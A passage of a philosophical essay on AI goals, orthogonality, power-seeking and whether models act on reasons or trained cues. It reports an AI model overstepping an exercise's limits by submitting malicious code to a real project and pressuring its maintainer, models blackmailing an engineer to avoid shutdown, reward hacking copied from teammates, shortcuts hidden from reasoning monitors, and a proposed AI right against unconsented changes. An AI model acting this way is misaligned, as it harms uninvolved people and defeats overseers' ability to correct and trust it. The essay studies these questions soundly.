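Moynihan quotes Negarestani's view that scientists should try to explain how physical processes make thinking possible, but that it would be "a category mistake" to expect this to explain thoughts as moves governed by rules. Moynihan adds that the gap between facts and norms is a difference in what we use sentences for, not a division of the world into two kinds of thing. "The machine shows 8" describes a display, while "It should show 7" assesses it. He compares trying to capture the assessment with descriptions alone to welding with a hammer. On this view, a reasoning machine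 would be nothing more than a physical system that computes, but the computation wouldn't fully explain its reasoning.

The reductionist can ask those who say that mind is what it does to define "function". If somebody could list everything a system must do to count as reasoning, without using words like "correct" or "justified", that list would be a reduction. If nobody can write such a list, their claim gives engineers very little to build from.

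The neorationalists can accept the second possibility. Parents teach a child to reason by correcting her, using standards they couldn't list in full, and people might teach a machine the same way. Building a reasoner therefore doesn't require reducing reason, but it does require teachers who can already reason. Our distant ancestors had no such teachers, so creatures that didn't reason must somehow have given rise to creatures that did. Neither Negarestani nor Wolfendale has shown that a full account of that change would leave anything out.

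## Could a highly intelligent system have any aim at all?

People's expectations about an intelligent machine's goals depend largely on how they define intelligence. If intelligence is skill at reaching goals, as on Legg and Hutter's scale, greater intelligence makes a machine better at reaching its goals without necessarily improving the goals. If intelligence includes asking whether a goal is worth pursuing, a very intelligent machine might give up a bad goal on its own, though it might also give up a good one.

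### Bostrom's thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the first view its best-known form, the orthogonality thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom's examples include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and making as many paperclips as possible. The name comes from a graph with intelligence and final goals on axes at right angles, where a position on one axis doesn't limit the position on the other.

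The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a version of the thesis that excludes such cases, as well as goals that are too complex to use, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe.

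Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be excellent at planning how to avoid pain on other days. Someone who thinks that reason involves more than finding means to ends can therefore accept the thesis, as long as they don't count the rest of reason as part of intelligence.

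The thesis draws support from David Hume's view that beliefs can't motivate anyone to act without a desire. Learning that a glass contains poison will stop a woman from drinking only if she wants to live or avoid pain. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every fact about what is good and have no inclination to do it. Bostrom points out that the thesis could be true even if some beliefs can motivate people on their own. A machine might have other desires strong enough to override those beliefs, or it might be very intelligent without ever forming them. It might even work so differently from us that it had nothing we would call a belief or a desire.

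Armstrong argues that to deny the orthogonality thesis, someone would have to believe that, for some goal, no efficient system with that goal could exist, so even a society with huge resources and a million years to build one would be bound to fail. This is hard to believe about the goal of making paperclips. But his argument shows only that such a system is possible. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* points out that people easily confuse this with a claim about how likely an intelligent system is to have one goal rather than another.

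*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip case highly unrealistic. What an evolved creature learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so its intelligence and values develop together. This is a good reason not to expect paperclip-makers to evolve. It applies less to machines, because their developers choose what to reward (though the CoinRun agent showed that the reward doesn't determine the aim). Armstrong himself uses the thesis only to warn that designers can't count on high intelligence to produce good goals, so they have to work carefully to instil them.

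### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to the way others use the thesis to argue that AI could wipe out humanity. They set out the argument roughly like this:

1. People may well build superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
3. So superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity's existence.

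The first step is plausible because a superintelligence is supposed to be like human intelligence but far better at almost everything. Müller and Cannon call this general intelligence and think it includes the ability to reflect on goals. The second step is plausible only for instrumental intelligence. If "intelligence" changes meaning between the two steps, the conclusion doesn't follow.

Müller and Cannon's example is an imaginary program called AlphaGo+++, which aims only to win at the board game Go. To become dangerous, it has to realise that it can't win if somebody turns it off, that it could bribe its opponent, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. They ask why a system that could think of all this would never think that some things matter more than winning at Go. An adult playing chess with a small child may let the child win, because she remembers that they are playing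 for fun.

Suppose a stationery firm tells a very capable system to make as many paperclips as possible. Then offices stop using paper, orders stop, and a million boxes pile up in the warehouse. The system evaluates whether to make more. If it was making paperclips to help the firm, it will stop, since nobody will buy them. Dropping a means that no longer serves its end takes only instrumental reasoning. If paperclips are its final goal, the lack of orders doesn't matter, and it will keep making them and look for more storage space.

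The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, considers a system whose final goal is to maximize paperclips and which asks whether preserving ecosystems would be a better one. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and the only one it has is the number of paperclips. If keeping its goal would lead to a billion paperclips and changing it would lead to a thousand, the system will keep its goal. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goal if it still has that goal later, so it has a reason to prevent anyone, including itself, from changing it.

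Häggström also describes an exception, in which a machine that values paperclips changes its goal. A more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first machine adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the first machine agrees, the more powerful one will maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10^17 paperclips. The first machine changes its goal for the sake of paperclips.

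Häggström concludes that both steps of the argument can be about instrumental intelligence. He seems to be right about the danger, because a system that never doubted its goal could still outwit everyone who tried to stop it. Müller and Cannon themselves accept that a highly capable instrumental system could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly. They think designers should be concerned mainly with this risk, and that controlling such a system is a different problem from controlling a superintelligence.

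But Häggström's account of reflection assumes that a system can judge a new goal only by the goal it already has. A woman who wonders whether her career is worth pursuing can judge it by the other things she cares about. A system with a single final goal cares about nothing else, so whether it could reject that goal depends on whether reasons can motivate it without a desire it already has.

### Understanding a reason without being moved by it

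Häggström argues that a highly intelligent system might not come to believe that killing everyone is bad, since an intelligent system avoids false beliefs as well as finding true ones. Suppose a program's goal is to win at Go. If "bad" means "leading to fewer wins at Go", it is false that killing everyone is bad, and the program is right not to believe it. Hardly anybody means that by "bad", so Häggström also considers meanings that don't depend on the program's goal, such as "increasing suffering". The program could easily work out that killing everyone was bad in this sense, but he imagines it responding, "Yes, but so what".

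A chess player with the white pieces may see that a move would be excellent for Black without wanting Black to play it. Similarly, a machine might know all the moral arguments against what it was doing and use them only to predict who would try to stop it.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes an experiment with a language model. The model was asked what a superintelligent computer would do if its only aim were to cure cancer as fast as possible, and whether it would consider giving everybody tumours to speed up the research. The model answered no and gave the right moral reasons. This is good evidence against the old fear that a powerful machine would misunderstand its instructions in a way no sensible person would. It is much weaker evidence about what motivates a machine, since a machine could give those reasons without being moved by them.

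Müller and Cannon doubt that anyone can have moral insight without any motivation to act on it. On one view, judging that an act is wrong partly means counting this against doing it, so a machine that gives wrongness no weight in its decisions has only learned what other people call wrong. This may be correct, but such a machine could still harm anyone in its way.

### Would it discover what is good?

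Moral realists hold that some things are good or bad regardless of what anyone thinks about them. In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) compares this view of morality with mathematics, where a person, an AI and an extraterrestrial who reason correctly will all accept the same theorem. If morality is like mathematics in this way, a very intelligent machine might discover moral truths and come to share whichever of our values are correct.

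Häggström points out that moral realism isn't enough. Any sufficiently intelligent agent would also have to be able to find out what is good, and knowing it would have to make the agent act accordingly, a claim philosophers call internalism. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical about it, but he admits that if it were true, much of his reasoning about the paperclip-maker would fail. He assumes in that reasoning that a system can have a fixed final goal, which is part of what he is trying to show.

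Even if all three claims are true, what is good might not be good for us. In a 2014 book, Bostrom considers the possibility that only pleasure matters. A machine that acted on this might turn all the matter it could reach into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains are unlikely to be the best design. So the chance that the three claims are true reduces the danger without removing it:

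risk = (1 − p) × a + p × b

Here p is the probability that all three claims are true, a is the risk if at least one is false, and b is the risk if all three are true. If p is 0.4, a is 10% and b is 1%, the risk is 6.4%.

Sekatskaya accepts that moral realism doesn't guarantee that an intelligent machine would act morally. She thinks that recognising a duty is different from being compelled to do it, because a free agent can always do wrong. If so, a machine could discover what is good and ignore it. She also argues that if a machine were a moral agent, it would have a duty to disobey its designers whenever their list of values conflicted with the true one.

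She advises people to stop trying to impose values on advanced systems by threatening to retrain or delete them, which she thinks teaches them to hide their aims. She recommends offering them rights and a contract that benefits both sides instead. But one of these rights is protection from changes they haven't agreed to. If a machine with this right turned out to have bad aims, its designers would have given up their main way of correcting it.

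### Would it insist on its freedom?

Kantians don't need a realm of moral facts for the machine to discover. They think that certain principles follow from reasoning about what to do. Armstrong mentions the philosopher Alan Gewirth, who argued in *Reason and Morality* (1978) that every agent must respect every other agent's freedom and well-being. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. I act for purposes that I think are worth achieving.
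2. I need freedom and some well-being to achieve any purpose, so I must regard them as necessary.
3. I must therefore claim a right to them.
4. My only ground for claiming this right is that I am an agent with purposes.
5. Other agents have the same ground, so I must accept that they have the same right.

If this argument is sound, a paperclip-maker that violates people's rights contradicts itself. The third step is the weak point, because the paperclip-maker needs its freedom and will defend it, but doesn't have to claim that anyone *ought* to leave it free. Similarly, a burglar needs the householder to stay asleep but doesn't claim a right to it. A Kantian can answer that a being which never claims anything as its right isn't reasoning with others. That may be true, but then the argument applies only to machines that do reason with others.

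Hegelians expect reasoners to revise their aims together and over time, rather than derive them from a single principle. Samuel Hammond draws a warning from this in *Hegel and the AI Mind* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2025). People usually treat alignment, the task of making an AI system's aims fit what humans want, as specifying the right values. Hammond describes a "metaphysical" alignment problem that would remain even if developers did this perfectly. On this view, higher intelligences invariably pursue freedom for its own sake, because moral autonomy is built into the logic of thinking about one's own thinking.

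Hammond finds the problem in the German philosophers who followed Kant. J.G. Fichte told his students to pay attention to the wall and then to themselves paying attention to it, so that they would notice a self distinct from everything else. Hammond compares this to jailbreaking, the practice of talking a language model out of its restrictions. Hegel thought the French Revolution came from a new awareness of freedom in the abstract, and Hammond calls the Terror that followed "a world-historic alignment failure".

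The argument doesn't justify the word "invariably". Someone who can question her job may decide it is worth doing and stay. A machine that could question its aims might likewise conclude that looking after patients was the best thing it could do. It would be free in Kant's sense if it acted on a principle it accepted for good reasons, which needn't involve escaping from anyone. Hegelians also disagree about which machines the warning would apply to. On Suther's view, for example, a machine that wasn't alive would have no freedom to pursue.

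But if Hammond is right, better training won't solve the problem. Developers would have to avoid building systems that reflect on themselves in this way, or prepare to live with systems that make their own choices.

### Land: intelligence for its own sake

Nick Land rejects the orthogonality thesis on non-moral grounds. Pollack, in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, quotes Land's summary of the thesis as the claim that "values are transcendent in relation to intelligence", meaning that they come from outside it. Land thinks some values belong to intelligence itself. He and Bostrom agree that whatever a system's final goal is, it will usually do better if it survives, has more resources and becomes more intelligent. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence and regards these aims as means, but Land thinks they are the only final aims that matter. He argues that nature has never produced a final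 value except by exaggerating a means, and that a system devoted to improving its own intelligence will defeat any system that pursues something else.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* restates this more cautiously. It accepts that pure reason can't compel a mind to have a particular aim, and claims only that competition favors systems whose goals involve becoming more intelligent and keeping their options open. Suppose two systems can each increase their resources by 50% a year, but the second uses a tenth of what it has to make paperclips at the end of each year. The second system then grows by 35% a year, and after twenty years the first is about eight times as large.

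But the paperclip-maker could put off making paperclips until it had won. While it waited, it would grow exactly as fast as its rival, so competition would give neither an advantage. Selection of this kind removes impatient systems, whatever their final goals are. It also stops once one system has no rivals left, and that system could then do whatever it had wanted all along. So competition gives us reason to expect systems that seek intelligence, but not that they seek it for its own sake.

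Land also welcomes the outcome. In Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), Negarestani, whom Land once influenced, objects that Land has turned selection into a theory of justification, in which whatever survives deserves to survive. Negarestani grants that hunting and being hunted probably helped to produce our ability to think. But he says that taking predation as the model of reason is "to treat winning as proof, and domination as verification". Even a cheat relies on the difference between a valid argument and a successful one, because people fall for a bad argument only if they think it is a good one.

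This is a good answer to Land's enthusiasm, but not to his prediction, because a machine that didn't deserve to win might win anyway. Le thinks Land can answer all of Negarestani's objections. Negarestani has a better reply to the prediction when he points out that people can change the conditions that decide what survives. A market that rewards companies for releasing the most capable system first will favour different machines from one that makes them show their systems are safe. Land's only advice to designers is to stop resisting. Negarestani's argument suggests building institutions in which people can challenge, check and reverse decisions.

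### Does intelligence lead to power-seeking?

Wolfendale thinks Bostrom and Yudkowsky start from a mistaken picture of agents. Decision theorists describe an ideal agent as one that maximises utility, a number assigned to each possible outcome according to how much the agent prefers it. In his Aeon essay, Wolfendale argues that this assumption, not intelligence itself, makes the pursuit of power look inevitable.

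A system given an order for exactly 1,000 paperclips might count them and be 99.9% sure that they are all there. A person would stop there. A system that maximises its chance of having filled the order will count again, build a better counting machine and post a guard on the warehouse, because each step makes success very slightly more likely. Such a system never has enough power, even if its goal is modest.

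Wolfendale says that most of what people do doesn't optimise anything, and that our preferences are incomplete and change over time. For example, someone may be unable to choose between becoming a nurse and a sailor. If the two careers had exactly the same utility for her, an extra £10 a year for sailors would make her choose sailing. It doesn't, so her preferences don't seem to fit on a single scale.

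Wolfendale is right that a clever agent needn't be a maximiser. But an agent can have a limited interest in power without being one. Bostrom's argument about self-preservation requires only that an agent has some goal for the future and can do more to achieve it if the agent still exists. A person with many changing projects also needs money, health and freedom of movement. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds that agents with most possible final goals tend to seek power in a certain sense, at least if they are instrumentally rational. Wolfendale's objection removes the reason to expect an unlimited appetite for power, but an autonomous machine could still have a strong interest in keeping its electricity supply.

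Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, explains this with Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity. If a saw is to cut wood, it has to be made of something hard. Similarly, if a system is to run a factory for ten years, it has to keep working for ten years. Fourie regards AI systems as artefacts whose ends, like a bed's, come from their makers and users, so he doesn't think they need purposes of their own for such tendencies to arise. He advises designers and regulators to manage these tendencies as a normal feature of advanced systems instead of hoping to eliminate them.

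### Can alignment replace moral judgement?

The philosopher Yuk Hui argues in *Kant Machine* (2026) that a machine could behave well without being moral. He proposes replacing Turing's test with a "Kant test" of whether a machine can lay down moral principles for itself, rather than just imitate the conversation of someone who does. According to Roome (2026), in *Book Review*, Hui thinks current systems fail because moral action requires freedom and a kind of reflective judgement that can't be fully calculated. Roome concludes that alignment can't replace autonomous moral judgement.

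For example, a hospital might train a system to follow its rules about which patients to treat first. Then a patient arrives for whom following the rules would be cruel, which the people who wrote them didn't foresee. A good nurse would see that the rules shouldn't apply, but a perfectly aligned system would reproduce the writers' judgement, including their oversight.

This is a fair point about what alignment can achieve, but many machines don't need moral judgement. A lift has none, and it is safe because engineers built it so that it can't fall. Hui's point matters when people let a system decide things they used to decide themselves. Wolfendale's response is to build machines that could judge as our equals. Hui, who is much more doubtful about machines, gives people a reason to keep making those decisions. Roome criticises Hui for treating moral judgement as something that happens inside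 one person's mind, when people develop it slowly in the company of others. Roome worries less about a machine that becomes conscious than about an overworked person who lets a fluent system do the judging and gradually loses the ability to judge.

### Would revisable aims be safer?

A clear advantage of a system that can revise its aims is that its designers can explain their mistakes to it. A system with a fixed final goal, such as making paperclips, has a reason to resist correction, and no argument about the goal's value will change that goal.

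But a fixed goal also protects good aims. Sekatskaya imagines a pill that would stop people caring about babies and might make them enjoy killing them. People who love babies would refuse it, even for a large reward, because of what they would do afterwards. A kind machine with fixed aims would refuse a similar pill for the same reason. A machine open to persuasion might be persuaded to take it by a clever argument.

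Which kind is safer depends on how well the machine tells good arguments from bad ones. Suppose 80 out of 100 systems start with good aims. If reflection corrects half of the bad ones and corrupts 5% of the good ones, 86 will end up with good aims. If it corrects only a tenth of the bad ones, 78 will, fewer than the 80 there would have been without reflection.

Even a system that reasoned well would be harder to predict. Its designers could test its aims before releasing it, but those tests would be less reliable evidence of its aims a year later, after it had thought of arguments that hadn't occurred to them. It also might not be obedient, because a machine that changes its aims when it sees a good reason won't necessarily let people change them when they ask.

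Häggström, developing a suggestion of Armstrong's, describes a possibility between systems being able to have any goal and there being a single true morality. A system that keeps revising its goal may be able to settle on only a limited number of goals, and which one it settles on may depend on where it started. Designers would then need to find out which starting points lead to good goals. They could begin by giving a system good and bad arguments for dropping one of its aims and seeing which it accepts.

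## Do present AI systems act on reasons or on whatever training rewarded?

A hotel receptionist refuses to tell a stranger a guest's room number. She may be protecting the guest, or she may only have learned that her manager praises her for refusing. Watching her refuse more strangers won't show which, because both explanations predict it. But suppose the guest calls the desk and asks her to send his sister up at six. When the sister asks for his room number, the reason for refusing is gone, although her request sounds like any stranger's. Or suppose a man carrying flowers asks which door he should leave them at. He doesn't say "room number", but the reason for refusing still applies.

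| Who asks | Is there a reason to refuse? | Is it the usual request? | If she acts on the reason | If she acts on the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger | Yes | Yes | Refuses | Refuses |
| The sister the guest is expecting | No | Yes | Tells her | Refuses |
| The man with flowers | Yes | No | Refuses | Tells him |

The same test works for a machine. We can find out whether it responds to reasons by changing the reason, keeping the cues that training rewarded the same, and seeing whether its behavior changes accordingly. Moving the coin in CoinRun tested an agent's aims in this way.

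A single correct response is weak evidence that a machine acts on reasons, because the machine learns about reasons through words and images, and training may have rewarded the right response to those words. If developers had trained a robot receptionist on thousands of examples of guests giving permission, "the guest has agreed" would be just another cue. It would be harder to explain the robot's behavior by cues if it adjusted correctly to many reasons its developers had never thought of, since each new case would require another cue.

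Acting on reasons and acting as training rewarded can also be the same thing. Parents praise children for considering other people, and some children come to do so even when nobody is there to praise them. The test is about what training produced, so a machine could pass it entirely because of its training.

### Telling a model that its target is real

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, came close to running this test after one of its evaluations went wrong. In July 2026 it gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a hacking exercise to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on and switched off the usual safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.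 In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise, but the model had referred to the people it targeted as "personas". The attempt caused no real harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode from just before the model submitted the code. During long tasks, a summary periodically replaces the full record of a model's work, so the researchers could change what the model knew by editing the summary. They removed misleading words like "persona" and added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the model was on the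 real internet. They left the task unchanged. The model then carried on, while another program simulated the results of its actions so that nothing reached the outside world. In separate runs, the researchers asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

With about four clarifications, the model usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in each of 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only three of 25.

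The facts that made the attack wrong didn't stop the model, but an order usually did. This fits the view that it acts on what training rewarded. Developers reward models for finishing tasks and following explicit instructions, and may have done less to make them act on facts about harm in the middle of a long task.

Alternatively, the model may have responded to reasons but been mistaken about the facts. It often stated that the maintainer was simulated, and a soldier who believes she is firing at a dummy isn't ignoring a reason not to shoot people. But the model's reasons for believing the maintainer was simulated were poor. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in models' answers about whether the maintainer was real. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that somebody had staged the project, though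 many human programmers keep such a file. In 12%, it cited the date, 2026, though that was the correct date.

All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which let the model carry on. In further runs, the researchers repeated their question after every turn, and the model answered "simulated" more often as the task went on. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. They suggest that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusions help them finish, although they had no detailed information about the training. Anthropic separately investigated its own incidents and found similar "biased reasoning", along with what it called recklessness.

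The model may at least have recognised that it needed a justification, as people who make excuses do. But training may also have rewarded a habit of writing justifications before acting. The model's conduct stayed the same when the evidence changed, so it doesn't seem to have acted on the justifications it wrote.

Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also frequently continued the attack in conditions where they answered that it would harm a real person. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch between answers and actions in just three models, including Mythos 5.

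### Two perfect scores

The researchers also ran eight models through 100 other simulated exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Astra's figure is hard to interpret because it usually wrote, correctly, that the results it was getting were fabricated. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver the code.

These two perfect scores may have different explanations. The grounds for holding back in Opus 5.5's written reasoning were mainly harm or the limits of the task. In GPT-5.5's they were mainly practical obstacles, so it might have gone ahead if the attack had been easier. An experimenter could check this by removing the obstacles without changing the harm.

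Opus 5.5's score is open to a different doubt, because the newer Claude models suspected much more often than Mythos 5 did that the exercise was a test of their alignment. A model that behaved well only when it suspected a test would still score well. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore say they can't tell how much of the newer models' better conduct comes from better alignment.

### A penalty on written reasoning

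Much of this evidence comes from what models write before they act, and training can make that writing misleading. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an accident at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways of scoring well without doing the task properly) was applied to a model's written reasoning during training. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

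Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more details from Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), about a small training run with a penalty on reasoning. The run didn't contribute to any released model. During training, features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in the model's solutions. If shortcuts themselves increased by the same proportion, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run without the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the fall in mentions.

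Reward offers a simple explanation, which is that the model changed what it wrote because the penalty applied to what it wrote. The reason against taking shortcuts is that they leave the task undone, whether or not anyone mentions them. A model acting on that reason would have taken fewer shortcuts.

The figures don't show that the model had found a reason to stop mentioning its shortcuts, because a training algorithm makes penalised text less likely whether or not anything in the network represents the penalty or aims to avoid it. It would be better evidence of concealment if the model left out its shortcuts when it had grounds to think that someone would penalise its reasoning, and mentioned them again when it had grounds to think that nobody would.

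Written reasoning can still be useful despite the accident. Järviniemi and colleagues say they couldn't have understood the incident without it. But a model's stated reason is good evidence of why it acted only if changing that reason would also change the act.

### Seeing a teammate's cheat accepted

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) kept the rule the same and changed what agents saw other agents do, whereas AISI kept the task the same and changed the reason. An agent here is one working session of a model, with a few tools for reading, writing and testing code. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty, so every correct solution failed it. Their instructions forbade them to tailor their code to the tests, and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Some cheated anyway by writing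 code that gave the wrong answer the faulty test expected.

Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then gave agents a shared record of their teammates' work, which labelled each submission as accepted or rejected. Of those who saw a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The instructions still prohibited cheating, so in Brandom's terms the record showed a regularity without changing the norm.

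One of Vaid's two explanations is that the acceptance may have worked as permission, which is close to the agents responding to a reason. A new employee who sees everybody eating under a "No food at desks" sign may reasonably conclude that management no longer minds. In support of this explanation, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading one extra sentence, which stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Only 4 of 68 cheated with an empty record and no such sentence.

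The record may instead have supplied a method. Training rewards models for passing tests, and the record contained code that passed. Most agents copied the cheat even when the record labelled it as rejected, which is hard to explain as permission. In one experiment, the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the teammate had been penalized for the cheat. Copying fell from 96% to 68%, so most agents still copied something they had just seen punished.

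One of Vaid's variations did change the reasons a little. It kept the cheat's "accepted" label but added a note that the test was faulty, so passing it clearly didn't show that the code worked. With the note, GPT-4.1 copied the cheat 44% of the time instead of 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra 32% instead of 61%. GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, still copied it 81% of the time, down from 95%. These models seem to respond to such a reason to different degrees, though some may only have taken the note as a sign that someone would check.

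Claude Opus 5.5 saw the accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. It was the only Anthropic model in the experiments, and Vaid cites another study in which an older Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. So the result shows that a model can resist this kind of pressure, but not that Claude models generally do.

### People fail the test too

A machine's failures don't by themselves show that it can't reason, because people fail in similar ways and nobody infers that they can't reason. A smoker may sincerely say that cigarettes are killing her and then light another. People also copy one another. In experiments that Vaid cites, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of several lines matched another in length. When everyone else in the room gave the same wrong answer, they went along with it about a third of the time.

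But there is usually other evidence that the smoker believes what she says. She may smoke outside to protect her baby, buy nicotine patches, or ask a friend to hide her cigarettes. If her belief affected nothing but her answers to questions about it, we would suspect she had just learned what to say.

AISI's replay gives a little evidence for both answers. In some runs, a model reasoned about harm and dropped its plan to attack one target, although it later attacked the maintainer. This suggests that reasoning about harm can have some effect on what these models do. But when models stopped attacking, they usually didn't undo what they had already done to the maintainer. A person who stopped because she realised her victim was real would normally try to undo the damage or at least warn him.

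Vaid's agents also resemble people in conforming less when someone dissents. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing a single teammate cheat. Only 12 did when one honest teammate posted a warning that named the faulty test and the rule, and only 2 did when there were two warnings. Asch found that people conformed much less if even one other person gave the right answer. In both cases it is hard to tell whether the dissenter supplied a reason or just another example to follow. One could test this by having a teammate post a warning that gives a bad reason, such as that the code contains too many vowels, which agents that act on reasons should ignore.

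### Teaching the reasons

Even if present models respond to reasons inconsistently, training might make them better at it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to do this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. Earlier Claude models had behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair, and some models threatened to expose him. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved in three such dilemmas, involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

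| Extra training | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it behaves well and discusses its ethical reasons | About 3% |
| Conversations in which it advises people about their own dilemmas | About 1% |

The assistant does the right thing in both sets of similar dilemmas, so the large difference between them must come mostly from the reasons it gives. The advice was even more effective, although the model only had to talk to somebody else about what to do. Three million tokens of advice achieved as much as about 85 million tokens of similar dilemmas with reasons. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, and without this revision the rate was 19%.

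Training on the similar dilemmas also didn't improve the model's results on separate audits of its behaviour, while the model trained on advice did best on them overall. We would expect this if the advice had taught the model why blackmail is wrong, because a model that understood the reason could apply it to other situations without separate training for each.

This is also what one would expect if training had only made a certain kind of text more likely. Once a model has written that a threat would betray someone's trust, the text is more likely to continue with a decent act. Kutasov and colleagues think the bad behaviour came partly from stories. They suggest that when safety training hasn't covered a situation, the model falls back on how AIs behave in the fiction in its training data. Before the extra training, Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often in one dilemma when the AI in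 the scenario had a name other than Claude. The name gave it no reason to act differently, so in this case the model was responding to a cue.

The researchers don't believe that even the best of these methods would stop a model from learning shortcuts that its training rewards. The methods may have other limits too. Anthropic has used them on its released models since Claude Opus 4.5, and so presumably on Mythos 5, released a month after the research. When AISI asked Mythos 5 about the attack, it usually answered as a model trained on good advice should, but it attacked anyway when it had a difficult task to finish. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its alignment training may have carried over less well to long tasks than to direct questions.

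Kutasov and colleagues changed the model's training data but not the reasons in the dilemmas it faced. A more direct test would keep the story about the engineer and change what makes the act wrong. Suppose he asks the model to send the emails about his affair to his divorce lawyer. A model that understands why blackmail is wrong should send them, while one that has only learned to avoid other people's secrets will refuse.
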